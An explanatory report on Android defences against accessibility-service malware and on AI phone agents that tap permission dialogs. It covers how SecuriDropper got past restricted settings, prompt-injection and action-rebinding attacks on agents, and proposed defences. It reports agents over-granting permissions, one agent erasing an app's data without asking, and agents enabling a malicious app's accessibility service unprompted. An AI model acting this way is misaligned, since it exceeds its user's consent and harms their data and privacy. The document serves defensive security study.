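The user can lift the block for a single app by opening its page in Settings and choosing "Allow restricted settings". Google advises against this unless the user trusts the developer, but acknowledges that a legitimate app for people with disabilities may need it. The extra steps give the user time to reconsider, although attackers who can persuade someone to turn on an accessibility service can also guide them through these steps.

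### How SecuriDropper got around the origin test

Android 13 decided which apps to restrict by how they had been installed, rather than by keeping a list of trustworthy stores. App stores typically use a "session-based" installation interface, while browsers, file managers and messaging apps typically use a simpler one. Android restricted apps installed through the simpler interface and exempted the rest.

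However, any app can use the session-based interface. ThreatFabric pointed out this weakness in 2022, and in 2023 it found criminals selling a service that exploited it. The company named the malware SecuriDropper. It is a dropper, a program that installs other malware.

SecuriDropper used two apps. The first looked harmless and did not need accessibility access, so the restriction did not affect it. It installed the second app the way an app store would, so Android let the user turn on that app's accessibility service. According to SecurityWeek's *Dropper Service Bypassing Android Security Restrictions to Install Malware*, the second app was the SpyNote spyware in some cases and the Ermac banking trojan in others. Criminals advertised another service, Zombinder, with the same ability, but ThreatFabric could not establish a link between the two services.

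Store-style installation does not prove that a store supplied an app or that anyone checked it, but Google had treated it as evidence of the first and inferred the second. The installation method was a reasonable clue only until restricted settings gave malware developers a reason to choose store-style installation.

The restrictions in Android 13 and 14 still apply when someone opens a malicious file directly from a browser or a chat, and getting around them requires a second app. Kaspersky's conclusion that they would stop only old malware is therefore a little too harsh. But needing a second app added little work once criminals could buy a ready-made dropper.

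### What Android 15 changed

Android 15 extended restricted settings to more kinds of access. Android Authority's *Android 15 cracks down on sideloaded apps even harder to protect users* (2024) lists them from the compatibility rules that manufacturers have to follow:

| Access | What it allows | Restricted since |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Reading and operating other apps | Android 13 |
| Notification access | Reading other apps' notifications | Android 13 |
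| Display over other apps | Drawing overlays | Android 15 |
| Device administrator | Locking or erasing the phone | Android 15 |
| Usage access | Seeing which apps the user opens, and how often | Android 15 |
| Text messages | Reading all the user's text messages | Android 15 |
| Default phone or messaging app | Handling calls or texts for the whole phone | Android 15 |

The list now includes both kinds of access that the *Cloak and Dagger* attack combined, as well as the device administrator rights that TZRat uses to resist removal. Manufacturers must turn restricted settings on by default and let users lift the block for individual apps. Google strongly recommends, but does not require, that manufacturers not let users lift it for all apps at once.

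Google also prepared Enhanced Confirmation Mode, a better way to judge where an app came from. Android Authority's *Android 15 may make it even harder for sideloaded apps* (2024) describes a test version in which the phone would carry a factory-installed list of trusted apps and installers. An app from a trusted installer would escape the restriction unless its installation record marked it as a downloaded or local file. SecuriDropper's first app would not be on the list, so using the store's installation method would no longer get around the restriction.

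In that test version, the list was empty and the mode was off. In September 2024, Android Authority reported that Google still did not seem to have deployed the mode, and that apps installed through the store interface remained exempt. Android 15 protected more permissions, but there is no good evidence that its first release closed the gap SecuriDropper had used.

Malware from outside the Play Store still obtains accessibility access in 2026, as TZRat and the short-drama trojan in Taiwan show. The Taiwanese trojan installs a second app, as SecuriDropper did, which hints that it may get around Android's block on such access in the same way. But the second app has no icon and may serve mainly to hide the malware, and some victims may have lifted the block themselves.

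### Developer verification

Google's newest check on an app's origin, developer verification, requires developers to prove their identity to Google and register their apps. Otherwise, users can't install those apps through the normal process on certified Android phones. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that the rule took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. In January 2027, Google will begin extending it to every country, starting with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Over the following months, it will extend the rule to all other sources, including files that users download themselves.

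The September launch applied to participating stores, though *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) presents it as a change to sideloading. Most of the malware in the cases above spreads by other routes. The rule will affect that malware more once it covers downloaded files.

Google says that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide, so few users will probably notice the change. That figure does not measure how much malware the rule will stop, since malicious apps could make up a large part of the remaining installs.

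Verification identifies the developer but does not show that the app is safe. A criminal could register under a stolen or borrowed identity and then publish a trojan. Verification helps afterwards because Google can tie the trojan to an account and the criminal needs a new identity to start again. Students and hobbyists can skip the identity check by using a limited account, which lets them share apps with up to 50 authorised devices. That is too few for mass fraud but could be enough to target a few people.

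Users can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the "advanced flow". Google designed it for people who may have a scammer on the phone telling them what to press:

1. The user turns on developer mode in Settings.
2. The user confirms that nobody is coaching them.
3. The user restarts the phone and unlocks it again, which ends any call or remote session.
4. The user waits one day, then confirms the choice with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
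5. The user allows apps from unverified developers for seven days or indefinitely.

The waiting period is the most useful step because scammers depend on urgency, and a one-day delay gives the victim time to think or ask someone. But the user goes through the process only once. Anyone who chooses "indefinitely", even after careful thought about a single hobby project, can install any later app, including a malicious one, by tapping past one warning.

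Google also blocks some actions during phone calls to protect victims who are being coached by a scammer. According to The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026), Android can prevent users from sideloading apps, granting accessibility access or turning off Play Protect during a call. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android's strictest security mode gets a three-hour timeout*, reports that the accessibility and Play Protect blocks apply to calls with unknown contacts, and that the December 2026 update also blocks developer options during calls. A caller can therefore no longer guide a victim through the first step of the advanced flow or through wireless debugging while they talk. The blocks don't help when the instructions come from the malicious app itself.

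### Declaring an app to be an accessibility tool

The origin test gives the same result for a screen reader and a banking trojan if both are installed from files. The purpose test is meant to distinguish them. A developer whose service helps people with disabilities can set the isAccessibilityTool attribute to "true" in the service's metadata, a file inside the app that describes the service to Android. Android then classifies the service as an accessibility tool and exempts it from some restrictions.

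Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* sets out who may do this on the Play Store. Supporting people with disabilities must be the app's main purpose, and its store description should make clear whom it helps and how. Screen readers, switch controls, voice controls and braille systems qualify. Antivirus apps, automation tools, assistants, password managers, launchers, cleaners and monitoring apps do not. (A launcher replaces the phone's home screen.)

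Google Play checks the claim through a form. The developer describes a core feature that needs accessibility access, names the app's intended users and the types of disability it serves, and supplies a short video of the service being turned on and used. The form and approval process began in November 2021 for apps built for Android 12.

Apps on the Play Store that are not accessibility tools may still use the accessibility interface. Their developers must fill in a different form, and inside the app they must explain what data they collect through the service and get the user's agreement. Google prohibits these apps from using the interface to plan and carry out actions autonomously, which affects third-party AI agents, but permits automation that follows fixed rules written by a person.

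For people who turn on Advanced Protection, but not for most users, the declaration determines whether an app gets accessibility access.

### The accessibility rule in Advanced Protection

Advanced Protection is an optional mode that gives up some functions for stronger security. Google introduced it with Android 16, particularly for people who face targeted attacks, such as journalists and elected officials. A single switch turns on protections across the phone, and the user can't turn off most of them separately.

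The accessibility rule appeared in an experimental version of Android in February 2026, according to Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026). It reached Android 17 Beta 2 in March. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* describes a test with dynamicSpot, an app that uses an accessibility service to show pop-up notifications around the camera. With Advanced Protection on, the testers could not give dynamicSpot accessibility access on a Pixel 9a running the beta, but they could on a Pixel 10 Pro running Android 16.

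The beta also withdrew access from apps that already had it. This matters because a person may turn on Advanced Protection only after becoming suspicious, when malware is already on the phone.

Google kept the rule in the finished version. Lee (2026), a product manager at Google, announced on 1 October in *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe* that Advanced Protection in Android 17 automatically limits accessibility access to "verified applications categorized as Accessibility Tools". Lee lists this limit among the features available on all Android 17 devices.

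Under this rule, an app that makes no false declaration cannot use an accessibility service to read other apps, press "Allow" or navigate away from its own removal page, however persuasive its tutorial is. This is the closest Google has come to ending developers' sole control over what their services press, but Google only limits which developers may offer these services and still does not check what the services press.

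Malware with other kinds of access is harder to stop. For example, revoking TZRat's accessibility access might not end the debugging connection its operators use to stream the screen.

### Who vouches for a sideloaded app

The word "verified" in Google's announcement is important because developers write the declaration themselves. Earlier in 2026, Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) had instead described the rule as removing access from apps "not labeled as accessibility tools". A rule based only on the label would offer much less protection against a developer who lies than one that requires verification.

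Google's reviewers verify the declaration for apps on the Play Store, but a sideloaded app may not have gone through any store's review. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) explains that the Play Store rejects apps with false declarations and that Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, blocks them on users' phones. Outside the Play Store, then, catching a false declaration depends on Play Protect.

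A Play Protect scan is a weaker guarantee than a Play Store review, because a scanner has to detect a malicious app, whereas Google can refuse to approve an app for the Play Store until its developer has shown what it is for. Xu and colleagues got trojans past Play Protect by making only a trivial change to the files, though they were not testing false declarations, and Google may have improved the scanner since.

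Google's Play Store rules do not resolve the question, because they say verified accessibility tools are "identified by" the same attribute that the developer sets. Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android* says access will be limited to "verified accessibility tools" but does not explain how the phone recognises one. Most likely, Android checks the attribute, while the Play Store and Play Protect try to keep out apps that set it falsely. If Android instead checks for a record of Google's approval, the protection is stronger, but a genuine assistive app that Google has never reviewed would lose access.

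Advanced Protection also limits the damage from a false declaration by blocking the installation of apps from unknown sources, so a trojan that claims to be a screen reader should not get onto the phone while the mode is on. Apps that the user installed earlier are still a risk, as is malware that gets past a store's review.

On a phone that allows sideloading, the declaration is a weak basis for other defences. If Android let only accessibility tools draw over permission dialogs, for example, malware could try to qualify by setting the attribute. Google would need an on-device check that did not rely on the developer's declaration.

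Google has also begun to examine what apps do after they receive access. Its Live Threat Detection feature warns users about suspicious behaviour, including an accessibility service that continuously displays content too faint to see. On Android 17 it also looks for patterns such as an app hiding its icon and then launching from the background. Google planned to introduce these newer checks in the second half of 2026. They could catch an app that lied about its purpose, but only after the user had given it access. By then, the app may need only a few seconds to grant itself further permissions.

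### The three-hour pause

On 1 December 2026, Google added a way to suspend Advanced Protection for three hours. Lee and Farafonova (2026) say in *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* that the mode then turns itself back on. In *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection*, Keverenge (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to install an app from outside the Play Store. Previously, that user had to turn the mode off and remember to turn it on again, and anyone who forgot lost the protection indefinitely.

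A temporary pause is safer than turning the mode off and forgetting to turn it back on, but three hours is still enough time for malware to act. A user who pauses the mode to install a fake browser could also turn on its accessibility service, and the malware could then change settings and set up developer access before the mode resumed. Android might then revoke the malware's accessibility access without undoing everything the malware had done with it.

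Pausing Advanced Protection could also restore accessibility access to an app that had already lost it. According to Google's help page, when a user turns the mode off, the settings it covers return to their earlier state. If this also applies to accessibility access and to pauses, a suspicious app that lost access in October would get it back for three hours in December. It would be safer to leave such apps without access until the user grants it again.

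The same update moved USB protection into a set of "expert features" that users turn on individually. That set now also includes intrusion logging, which was already optional and keeps encrypted records for investigating an attack, but it does not include the accessibility rule. Organisations can now turn on the main protections for phones they manage, so some people will be subject to the accessibility rule because their employer chose it.

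### Hiding sensitive parts of an app

The third test leaves a service switched on but limits what it can access. A developer can mark part of an app, such as an account balance or a "Confirm payment" button, with a flag called accessibilityDataSensitive. According to Android Developers, only services declared as accessibility tools, such as screen readers, can then read or interact with the marked part.

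This prevents malware with an ordinary accessibility service from forging consent by pressing a marked button. If the malware opens a banking app, it may be able to reach the payment screen, but it can't read the one-time code there or press "Confirm". The user does not have to recognise the attack or make any decision.

Xu and colleagues had already tested this kind of protection on Android 14, although Manuel and Clifford present the flag as new in Android 16. In Android 16, Google linked the flag to an older setting, filterTouchesWhenObscured, which rejects taps made through another app's window. If a developer has turned that setting on for part of an app, Android now also treats that part as sensitive for accessibility services.

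Linking the two settings makes sense because both protect a decision that only the user should make. The touch filter rejects taps when the user may not have seen the button, and the accessibility flag rejects presses from a service that may not be acting for the user. The link also helps adoption, since apps that already filtered touches got the accessibility protection without new code. But apps that use neither setting are as exposed as before.

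Google recommends one of the two settings for login pages, payment screens and anything that displays personal or financial data. Vladimir Kozhevnikov, an engineer at the financial company Revolut, said in Google's announcement that Revolut had built its own defence against accessibility malware and would gradually move to the official one. Small developers, who have less money to build such a defence, probably depend on Android to provide it.

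The flag covers only what apps read through the accessibility interface. TZRat's video stream copies the display through a developer tool, so the operators might still see a balance that its accessibility service could not read. The flag also can't protect a password that the user types into a fake login form, because the form belongs to the malware. Like the accessibility rule in Advanced Protection, the flag exempts any service that Android accepts as an accessibility tool. On a phone where only Play Protect could block it, a sideloaded trojan that falsely declared itself an accessibility tool would also get this exemption.

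Android's own screens would benefit from the same protection. If Google marked the buttons in permission dialogs and the six-digit wireless debugging code this way, ordinary accessibility services could not grant themselves camera access or pair the phone with itself, while TalkBack and Switch Access would still work. TZRat can read that code, which suggests that Google has not protected it on the phones the trojan can attack, unless TZRat passes as an accessibility tool.

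### The dispute over apps that lose access

In 2017, Google gave the maker of a battery-saving app 30 days to explain to users how the app's accessibility service helped people with disabilities. Otherwise, Google might remove the app from the Play Store, according to the warning, which 9to5Google published. After protests, Google asked developers how they used accessibility services, and SecurityWeek reported that the answers would inform Google's decision. XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* says that Google then backed down and later returned to the subject with the isAccessibilityTool policy.

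Developers and users have good reasons to object to a rule based on an app's purpose. Many useful apps depend on the accessibility interface because Android gave them no other way to do their job. heise online's *Android 17* names the automation app Tasker, Smart Launcher and the password manager Bitwarden, which uses the interface to find the fields in login forms. A rule like the one in Android 17 could have cut off access for every popular app with an accessibility service in the 2017 survey by Fratantonio and colleagues. Users who turn on the strongest security mode may lose their password manager's form filling and then choose passwords that are easier to type.

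The rule also applies to apps that Google has approved. Google Play explicitly allows automation that follows fixed rules, and it reviews the apps that offer it. Advanced Protection still removes these apps' access, and users cannot exempt an individual app they trust, even one they have relied on for years.

The objection is stronger for disabled people, because whether an app is assistive depends on who is using it. A person with limited hand movement might use an automation app to replace twenty taps with one, and depend on it as much as someone else depends on Switch Access. Google acknowledges in its policy that a general voice assistant would not qualify as an accessibility tool, even though it would help people with motor impairments in some situations. A disabled journalist who faces targeted attacks could therefore have to choose between using the phone comfortably and securing it.

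Developers who distribute assistive apps outside the Play Store also face problems. Restricted settings prevents their users from turning on the accessibility service until they go through a hidden menu, and those users may be the people who find it hardest to reach. Advanced Protection blocks both new apps from unknown sources and updates to installed ones, so a sideloaded screen reader would stay on an old version, with any faults it contained. If its developer has never set the isAccessibilityTool attribute, a blind user may also find that the screen reader can no longer describe the payment button in a banking app. Honest developers face these problems even though a criminal can set the same attribute in a trojan.

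Others object to Google having this much control. Keep Android Open, a campaign against developer verification, warns that Google will block every app from an unregistered developer on every device, "with no opt-out". That claim is wrong as stated, because the advanced flow lets users install such apps after a delay. But the campaign is right that developers will need Google to approve their identity if they want people to install their apps in the normal way, even if they never use its store.

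Google's case for the limits is that criminals abuse the interface. Lee calls abuse of accessibility services a primary route for fraud and scams, and says a service made to operate the screen can also read private data, install malware or prevent its own removal. The trojans described above support this. Google can also point out that it has left recognised assistive tools alone, that Advanced Protection is optional, and that Tasker and Bitwarden can keep their access on phones without it. XDA Developers says Google now recommends alternatives for many features that once required an accessibility service, so some affected apps can switch to those.

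Making the mode optional is reasonable for someone who simply prefers an unusual home screen. Android Authority called the tradeoff fair for people who need such strong protection, and for most of them it probably is. But being able to leave the mode off does not adequately serve a disabled person who needs an app outside Google's categories, because that person did not choose to need it. The three-hour pause allows time to install an app, but it does not help much with an automation tool or a screen reader, which has to work all day.

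An exception for individual apps would meet the objection, but malware that now uses tutorial screens to persuade people to turn on an accessibility service could use them to request the exception first. Google could require the restart and one-day wait of the advanced flow, which it built for a similar problem, before Advanced Protection accepted any extra service. This would inconvenience a Tasker user once but seriously hinder a scam that depends on haste. It would not protect someone who still believed the scam's false explanation the next day.

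## Permission prompts when an AI agent does the tapping

Google designed its limits on accessibility services to keep malicious apps from pressing "Allow". A phone agent may press the same button without any malware, because its user wants it to operate apps. The trojan RatHat also uses an AI model to choose taps, but criminals set its task. Android reports the permission as "granted" whether the user, a trojan or an agent pressed the button.

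Suppose a user asks an agent to join a Zoom meeting, and Android asks whether Zoom may use the microphone. The agent's tap on "Allow" can come about in three ways:

1. The user told the agent to give Zoom the microphone.
2. The user did not mention the microphone, and the agent decided to allow it.
3. The agent meant to tap something else, and another app caused its tap to land on "Allow".

When an agent grants a permission, the decision is clearly the user's only if the user told the agent to grant it. The agent then carries out a choice the user has already made, as Switch Access does for a disabled person. An agent that decides for itself may still decide sensibly, for example by giving Zoom the microphone when the user joins a meeting, since the user probably wants to be heard. But it might also let Zoom read the user's contacts, which the user never asked for. If another app misdirected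 the tap, neither the user nor the agent chose to grant the permission.

A person who taps "Allow" without reading the dialog has still answered it, but when an agent decides for the user, the user has not answered, however carefully the agent weighs the request. Better judgement makes the agent's decisions less harmful but doesn't make them the user's consent. In all three cases the dialog can be genuine and in plain view, leaving only whether the user answered it in doubt.

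### How often agents allow too much

Agents often allow access that their task does not need. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a study from four universities in China and Japan, tested four models on 67 everyday tasks in five apps. Each model ran every task four times, and each time a synthetic permission dialog interrupted the task with a different request, for a total of 1,072 trials.

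Each set contained one request that supported the task and three that did not. For an agent setting an alarm, permission to send notifications counted as necessary, but microphone access to let the user silence the alarm by voice did not. Three outside experts judged the requests independently and largely agreed on which ones an agent should allow.

The researchers then repeated the trials with an added instruction reminding the agent to check whether the task required the permission. The table shows the share of requests that each model granted.

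| Model | Needed | Needed, with reminder | Not needed | Not needed, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.0% | 69.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 92.6% | 56.1% | 18.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 68.2% | 26.8% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 34.9% | 25.6% | 2.6% |

The reminder worked well for Gemini and Qwen, but it made GPT-5 deny most of the needed access. A stricter instruction, to work through four steps and deny anything not strictly necessary, cut unneeded grants to 1.5% or less for every model, but also cut needed grants to between 16.2% and 52.9%. Denying Zoom the microphone, for example, protects the user's privacy but prevents them from speaking in the meeting.

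The agents' decisions depended heavily on whether the app named in the dialog matched the task. During a calendar task, they granted a request in 26 of 32 trials when it came from the calendar app, and in none of 32 when the same request came from a music player. In another test, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts in order to share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar. The agents allowed this in 43 of 56 trials during calendar tasks and in 6 of 41 during music tasks. They seem to have trusted an app because they were already working in it, even when its stated reason was odd.

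Each test dialog stated why the app was requesting access, which gave the agents information that a real Android permission dialog does not. The tests also used only one agent framework, so the percentages may differ for other agents.

### Misleading text on the screen

Text on the screen can push an agent towards a bad decision. *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2025) is a benchmark that measures how often this happens. Its software changed text in both the screenshot and the tree of controls that the agent received, but only in places where an outsider could legitimately write, such as a product description or a social media post.

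The benchmark has two parts. In the first, agents carry out 58 tasks in eight apps on an emulated phone. The second has 840 single-step tasks built from 210 screenshots of 14 commercial apps. Together they provide more than 3,000 attack scenarios.

On the emulated phone, seven agents followed the misleading text in an average of 28.8% of trials when people had written it for the specific task. The rate was 24.8% when a program combined a false instruction with a mention of the task, and 9.8% for a bare instruction such as "Click here!" An outsider who can guess the agent's task therefore needs little skill to mislead it.

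One agent was asked to delete a single recipe and saw a false message that this could not be done. It concluded that the app was faulty, opened the phone's settings and erased all the app's data without asking the user. The agent had access to those settings, which no outsider could have reached directly.

Training gave only partial protection against misleading text. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on ordinary tasks followed such text in 46.4% of tests. Training it on examples that contained misleading text lowered the rate to 33.0%. The original model had the lowest rate, 27.9%, but it also got far fewer tasks right.

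Liu and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, so the rates they reported are a poor guide to current agents. The permission tests above, from August 2026, used later models, though these also have successors. Those tests did not repeat the benchmark, but the agents in them still made poor decisions when the screen contained no deliberate deception.

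### The observation-to-action gap

An agent can also make the right decision and still tap the wrong control. It captures the screen, sends the image to a model, waits for the model to choose an action, and then taps. The observation-to-action gap is the time between the screen capture and the tap's arrival. If the screen changes during this gap, the tap can land on a different control.

An agent can tap the wrong thing even without an attacker. Android Authority noted that a notification, an incoming call or an alarm could interfere with a slow agent's taps. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send a message but instead answers a call that arrived while it was choosing where to tap.

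People sometimes tap a window that has just popped up under their finger, but they usually notice the change, and they tap soon after looking. Android's protections rely on that speed. For instance, Protected Confirmation keeps its buttons inactive for one second, which is long enough to catch a person's stray tap. An agent may tap many seconds after it looked at the screen, when the buttons would already be active.

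Defences against overlays do not help when the screen changes after the agent looks at it and before its tap arrives. Both screens are genuine, and the one that receives the tap is fully visible and in front. The tap does not pass through another app's window, so Android has no untrusted touch to block. Hiding overlays has no effect because the new screen is not an overlay. The patches that probably fixed TapTrap do not apply either, since they deal with nearly transparent windows and long animations.

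The only problem is that the screen has changed since the agent looked at it. Android cannot detect this from a tap position alone, because the position does not identify the screen on which the agent based the tap.

### The action-rebinding study

Qian and colleagues showed that a malicious app can cause such a change on purpose, an attack they call action rebinding. Their study first appeared in January 2026, and that year's ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security accepted it. The malicious app needs no sensitive permissions, but the user has to ask the agent to do something in that app. While the agent is working out where to tap, the app brings a different screen to the front, and the tap lands there.

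The researchers attacked six open-source agents on Android 15. For the five whose timing they report, the average gap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. The attack had 15 goals, including sending a text message, deleting files and buying something online. A single misdirected tap succeeded every time, and with all six agents it was enough to grant a permission for photos or notifications.

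Attacks that needed several steps were less reliable. Mobile-Agent-v3 and Droidrun were vulnerable to all 15 attacks, while AppAgent was vulnerable to ten. The attackers had studied the phone's screens and the agents' speed in advance, so their attacks would probably fail more often on unfamiliar phones, although a criminal whose app is on thousands of phones can tolerate some failures.

Many apps ask for confirmation before a drastic action, which gives the agent a chance to reconsider. The researchers tested this with a request to confirm the deletion of files. The request was unrelated to the agent's task in half of the trials, while in the other half, text on an earlier screen had made it seem part of the task.

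| Agent | Accepted when unrelated to the task | Accepted when earlier text made it fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Droidrun | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| mobile-use | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| AppAgent | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| mobiagent | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| AutoGLM | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The agents refused the unrelated request in 59 of 60 trials but accepted the other in 34 of 60. Only AutoGLM reached 100% acceptance, although the study's introduction describes the change as an increase from 0% to 100%. Even AutoGLM withstood two of the full attacks that involved a confirmation, one to uninstall an app and one to delete all files.

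A confirmation dialog therefore works quite well when the only problem is a misdirected tap, because the agent sees the new screen before it answers. It works much less well once misleading text has prepared the agent to say yes, because the error is then in the agent's decision rather than in where its tap landed.

When the malicious app opened Android's accessibility settings, agents often enabled its accessibility service without further misdirection or any instruction to do so, reasoning that the app needed the service to work properly. Qian and colleagues do not say how often this happened, but it would mean that malware did not have to persuade the phone's owner to enable the service.

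Restricted settings would still apply to a sideloaded app, but an agent that can operate Settings might also lift the block. Android 17's Advanced Protection rule is stronger here because it has no switch to exempt a single app.

Malware scanners are unlikely to catch such an app before it acts. None of the 67 antivirus engines on VirusTotal or the 48 on VirSCAN flagged the one the researchers submitted. The app contains no code for sending messages or deleting files, because the agent does these things for it.

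### What would prevent a wrong grant

Qian and colleagues did not test any defences. Other researchers and Google's engineers have partly built some, each of which deals with a different source of error.

| Remedy | What it could prevent | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the target again just before the tap | Misdirected taps after a visible change | Working desktop version, with attack tests |
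| Binding a tap to a named app | Misdirected taps that land in a different app | An idea for single taps, but Android code for whole sessions |
| Labelling agent input | Agent taps on controls that refuse them | Android code for accessibility services only |
| Reserving permission dialogs for people | Any agent tap on a permission dialog | Android code for preloaded assistants only |

None of these remedies would improve an agent's judgement. If misleading text persuades an agent to buy the wrong product, the agent will still tap the button it intended to, in the app it named.

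### Checking the target again

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, built a check that runs just before each click on an Ubuntu desktop. Across ten tasks with the model Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between screenshot and click averaged 6.51 seconds. The check takes a new screenshot and cancels the click if any of three comparisons fails:

1. It compares the area around the target with the same area in the screenshot that the agent used.
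2. It measures how much of the rest of the screen has changed, and allows no more than 0.2% of the pixels.
3. It looks for new windows with suspicious words in their titles, such as "security" or "warning".

The check adds less than a tenth of a second to each click. That is much shorter than a gap of several seconds, but the screen could still change between the check and the click. Xu did not use an AI model for the comparison because it would take about five seconds, long enough for the screen to change again.

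In tests, the check stopped all 180 attacks that used windows. The stronger evidence comes from 90 of them, which redirected the click in 75 of 90 trials without the check and in none with it. The other 90 are weaker evidence because they used windows that redirected no clicks even with the check switched off.

The check stopped one of 45 attacks that changed the inside of a web page but not its appearance, and only because an unrelated animation happened to change the picture. A browser or an app would have to verify its own controls to close this gap.

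Action rebinding replaces one app's screen with another's, so a similar check on Android would probably detect most cases, but Xu did not test it there. False alarms could be a bigger problem on a phone, where a video or an animated advertisement easily changes more than 0.2% of the screen. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but a check that raised one on 10% of clicks would still have about a 4% chance of raising none in 30. An agent that taps dozens of times per task needs a false alarm rate much lower than 10%.

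### Binding a tap to an app

Android already knows which app owns each window, so it can check whether the right app is in front more directly than an agent can by comparing pictures. The agent could send the name of the app it intends to tap along with the tap's position, and the input dispatcher would deliver the tap only if the window at that position belonged to that app.

Delivering each tap only to the app the agent named would prevent all misdirected taps on permission dialogs, provided the agent named the right app. The dialog belongs to Android's own permission app, so a tap meant for a notes app could never press "Allow". Checking the app at the moment of delivery, rather than earlier, would leave no time for the screen to change between the check and the tap.

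Binding would not help if the app stayed the same but its screen changed, for example if a "Buy" button appeared where "Cancel" had been. The agent could name the control as well as the app, but Qian and colleagues point out that complex apps often lack stable identifiers for their controls. This is one reason many agents tap by position.

Android has code for a coarser version. Google's Computer Control framework lets a preinstalled assistant operate other apps on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software. *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy* describes a strict setting under which only the apps named at the start of a session can open on that display. An app in the session could then open another app on the list, but not a banking app that was left off it. The list can contain up to six apps, according to Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*.

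Android itself should enforce the list of apps an agent may use. Qian and colleagues found that restricting an agent to certain apps without this enforcement made their attack more reliable. When the agent ended up in the wrong app, it treated this as an error and went straight back to the malicious one, which could then try again. If Android refuses to open apps outside the list, the agent's taps can't do harm in them.

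### Labelling the agent's taps

Liu and colleagues recommended that future systems distinguish people's actions from agents' actions, so that Android could apply different rules to each. If each tap were labeled with its source, a permission dialog could refuse taps from agents, or Android could at least record that an agent had granted the permission. A user who later found an unexpected grant would then know where it came from.

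Android can already attach such a label to taps and swipes from accessibility services. Norman's code change, *Stop non-tool A11yServices from injecting gestures onto sensitive views*, labels each of these gestures and adds a second label if the service has declared itself an accessibility tool. A control that its developer has marked as sensitive ignores these gestures unless they have the second label. In Norman's manual test, a swipe on the security page in Settings worked only when the test service declared itself a tool.

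The change, which Google can turn on or off, does not specifically recognise AI agents. An agent that works through an ordinary accessibility service gets the first mark, but some agents send their taps through Android Debug Bridge or through interfaces reserved for the phone's manufacturer. Android would have to label those routes too, or agent developers could use them to avoid the restriction.

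A label shows where a tap came from but not why the agent made it. A grant would carry the same label whether the user ordered it, the agent chose it or another app caused it. Android would have to refuse all three or get the user's answer another way.

Liu and colleagues also suggested that app developers label each piece of text an agent reads with its source, so that the agent would treat a message from Android differently from the same words in a stranger's post. This would help with misleading text, which labels on taps do not address.

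### Reserving permission dialogs for people

The simplest rule is that an agent may never answer a permission dialog. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* ends by proposing a milder alternative, in which a separate layer would approve well-understood, low-risk requests and pass the rest to the user. The paper does not test it.

Google's code for Computer Control goes further. Ramin describes three settings for which apps an agent can open on the virtual display, and all three exclude the app that draws permission dialogs. Under the two stricter settings, Android removes that app from the list even if the assistant has asked for it by name, and Ramin's automated tests check this. utzcoz (2026), an independent developer, also found in an analysis of Android's source code that Android always blocks the permission app during these sessions and has a screen to tell the user when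 it has blocked something.

The user can then take over. According to a description in the code that e Foundation hosts, handing over control moves the automated apps from the agent's display to the user's. The user can answer the dialog there, with TalkBack or Switch Access if necessary.

This prevents the agent from granting a permission, whether by its own decision or through a misdirected tap, without relying on it to detect the danger. Gemini's other safeguards depend more on the model. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* explains that Gemini "may pause" and ask the user to take over for passwords, payment details and sign-ins, and "aims to" ask for confirmation before certain other actions. A model that has misread the screen may not pause when it should.

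The rule also stops an agent from granting access when the user has told it to. For the Zoom call, the user only has to tap once. This is a bigger problem for someone who gives the agent a long job and comes back an hour later to find it waiting at the first dialog. It is worse still for a disabled person who relies on the agent because other ways of using the phone are slow or painful.

Too many requests would also weaken the protection, because people who see a dialog every few minutes may stop reading it. Google quotes Ashwini Rao, head of the company Eydle, who warns that consent fatigue is "exponentially worse" with continuous multi-step tasks. Google has an interest in this argument, which it uses to oppose European rules that would open screen automation to any app. But the concern is reasonable, and it is a reason to limit the rule to permission dialogs and a few other serious decisions.

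For now, the rule protects only people whose agent came with the phone and uses Computer Control. The open-source agents that Qian and colleagues attacked control the phone in other ways, and Android still treats their taps on "Allow" as the user's answer. Under the loosest of Ramin's settings, even a Computer Control agent could open other sensitive screens, including the accessibility settings, because those screens do not belong to the permission app.

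## Activity indicators and stop controls for phone agents

An agent kept away from permission dialogs can still order the wrong groceries, message the wrong person or delete a file. To catch such mistakes, the user needs an indicator that shows when the agent is working and a stop control that ends its task. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" when Gemini operates apps, and says its other safeguards do not guarantee protection.

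People use an agent so that they don't have to watch the phone. McCullough (2026) writes in *The Intelligent OS*, which announces Google's plans for agents on Android, that users now ask AI "to do the heavy lifting" instead of opening apps themselves. The indicator therefore has to catch the attention of someone busy with something else, and the stop control has to work on the first attempt.

### What the indicator and stop control need

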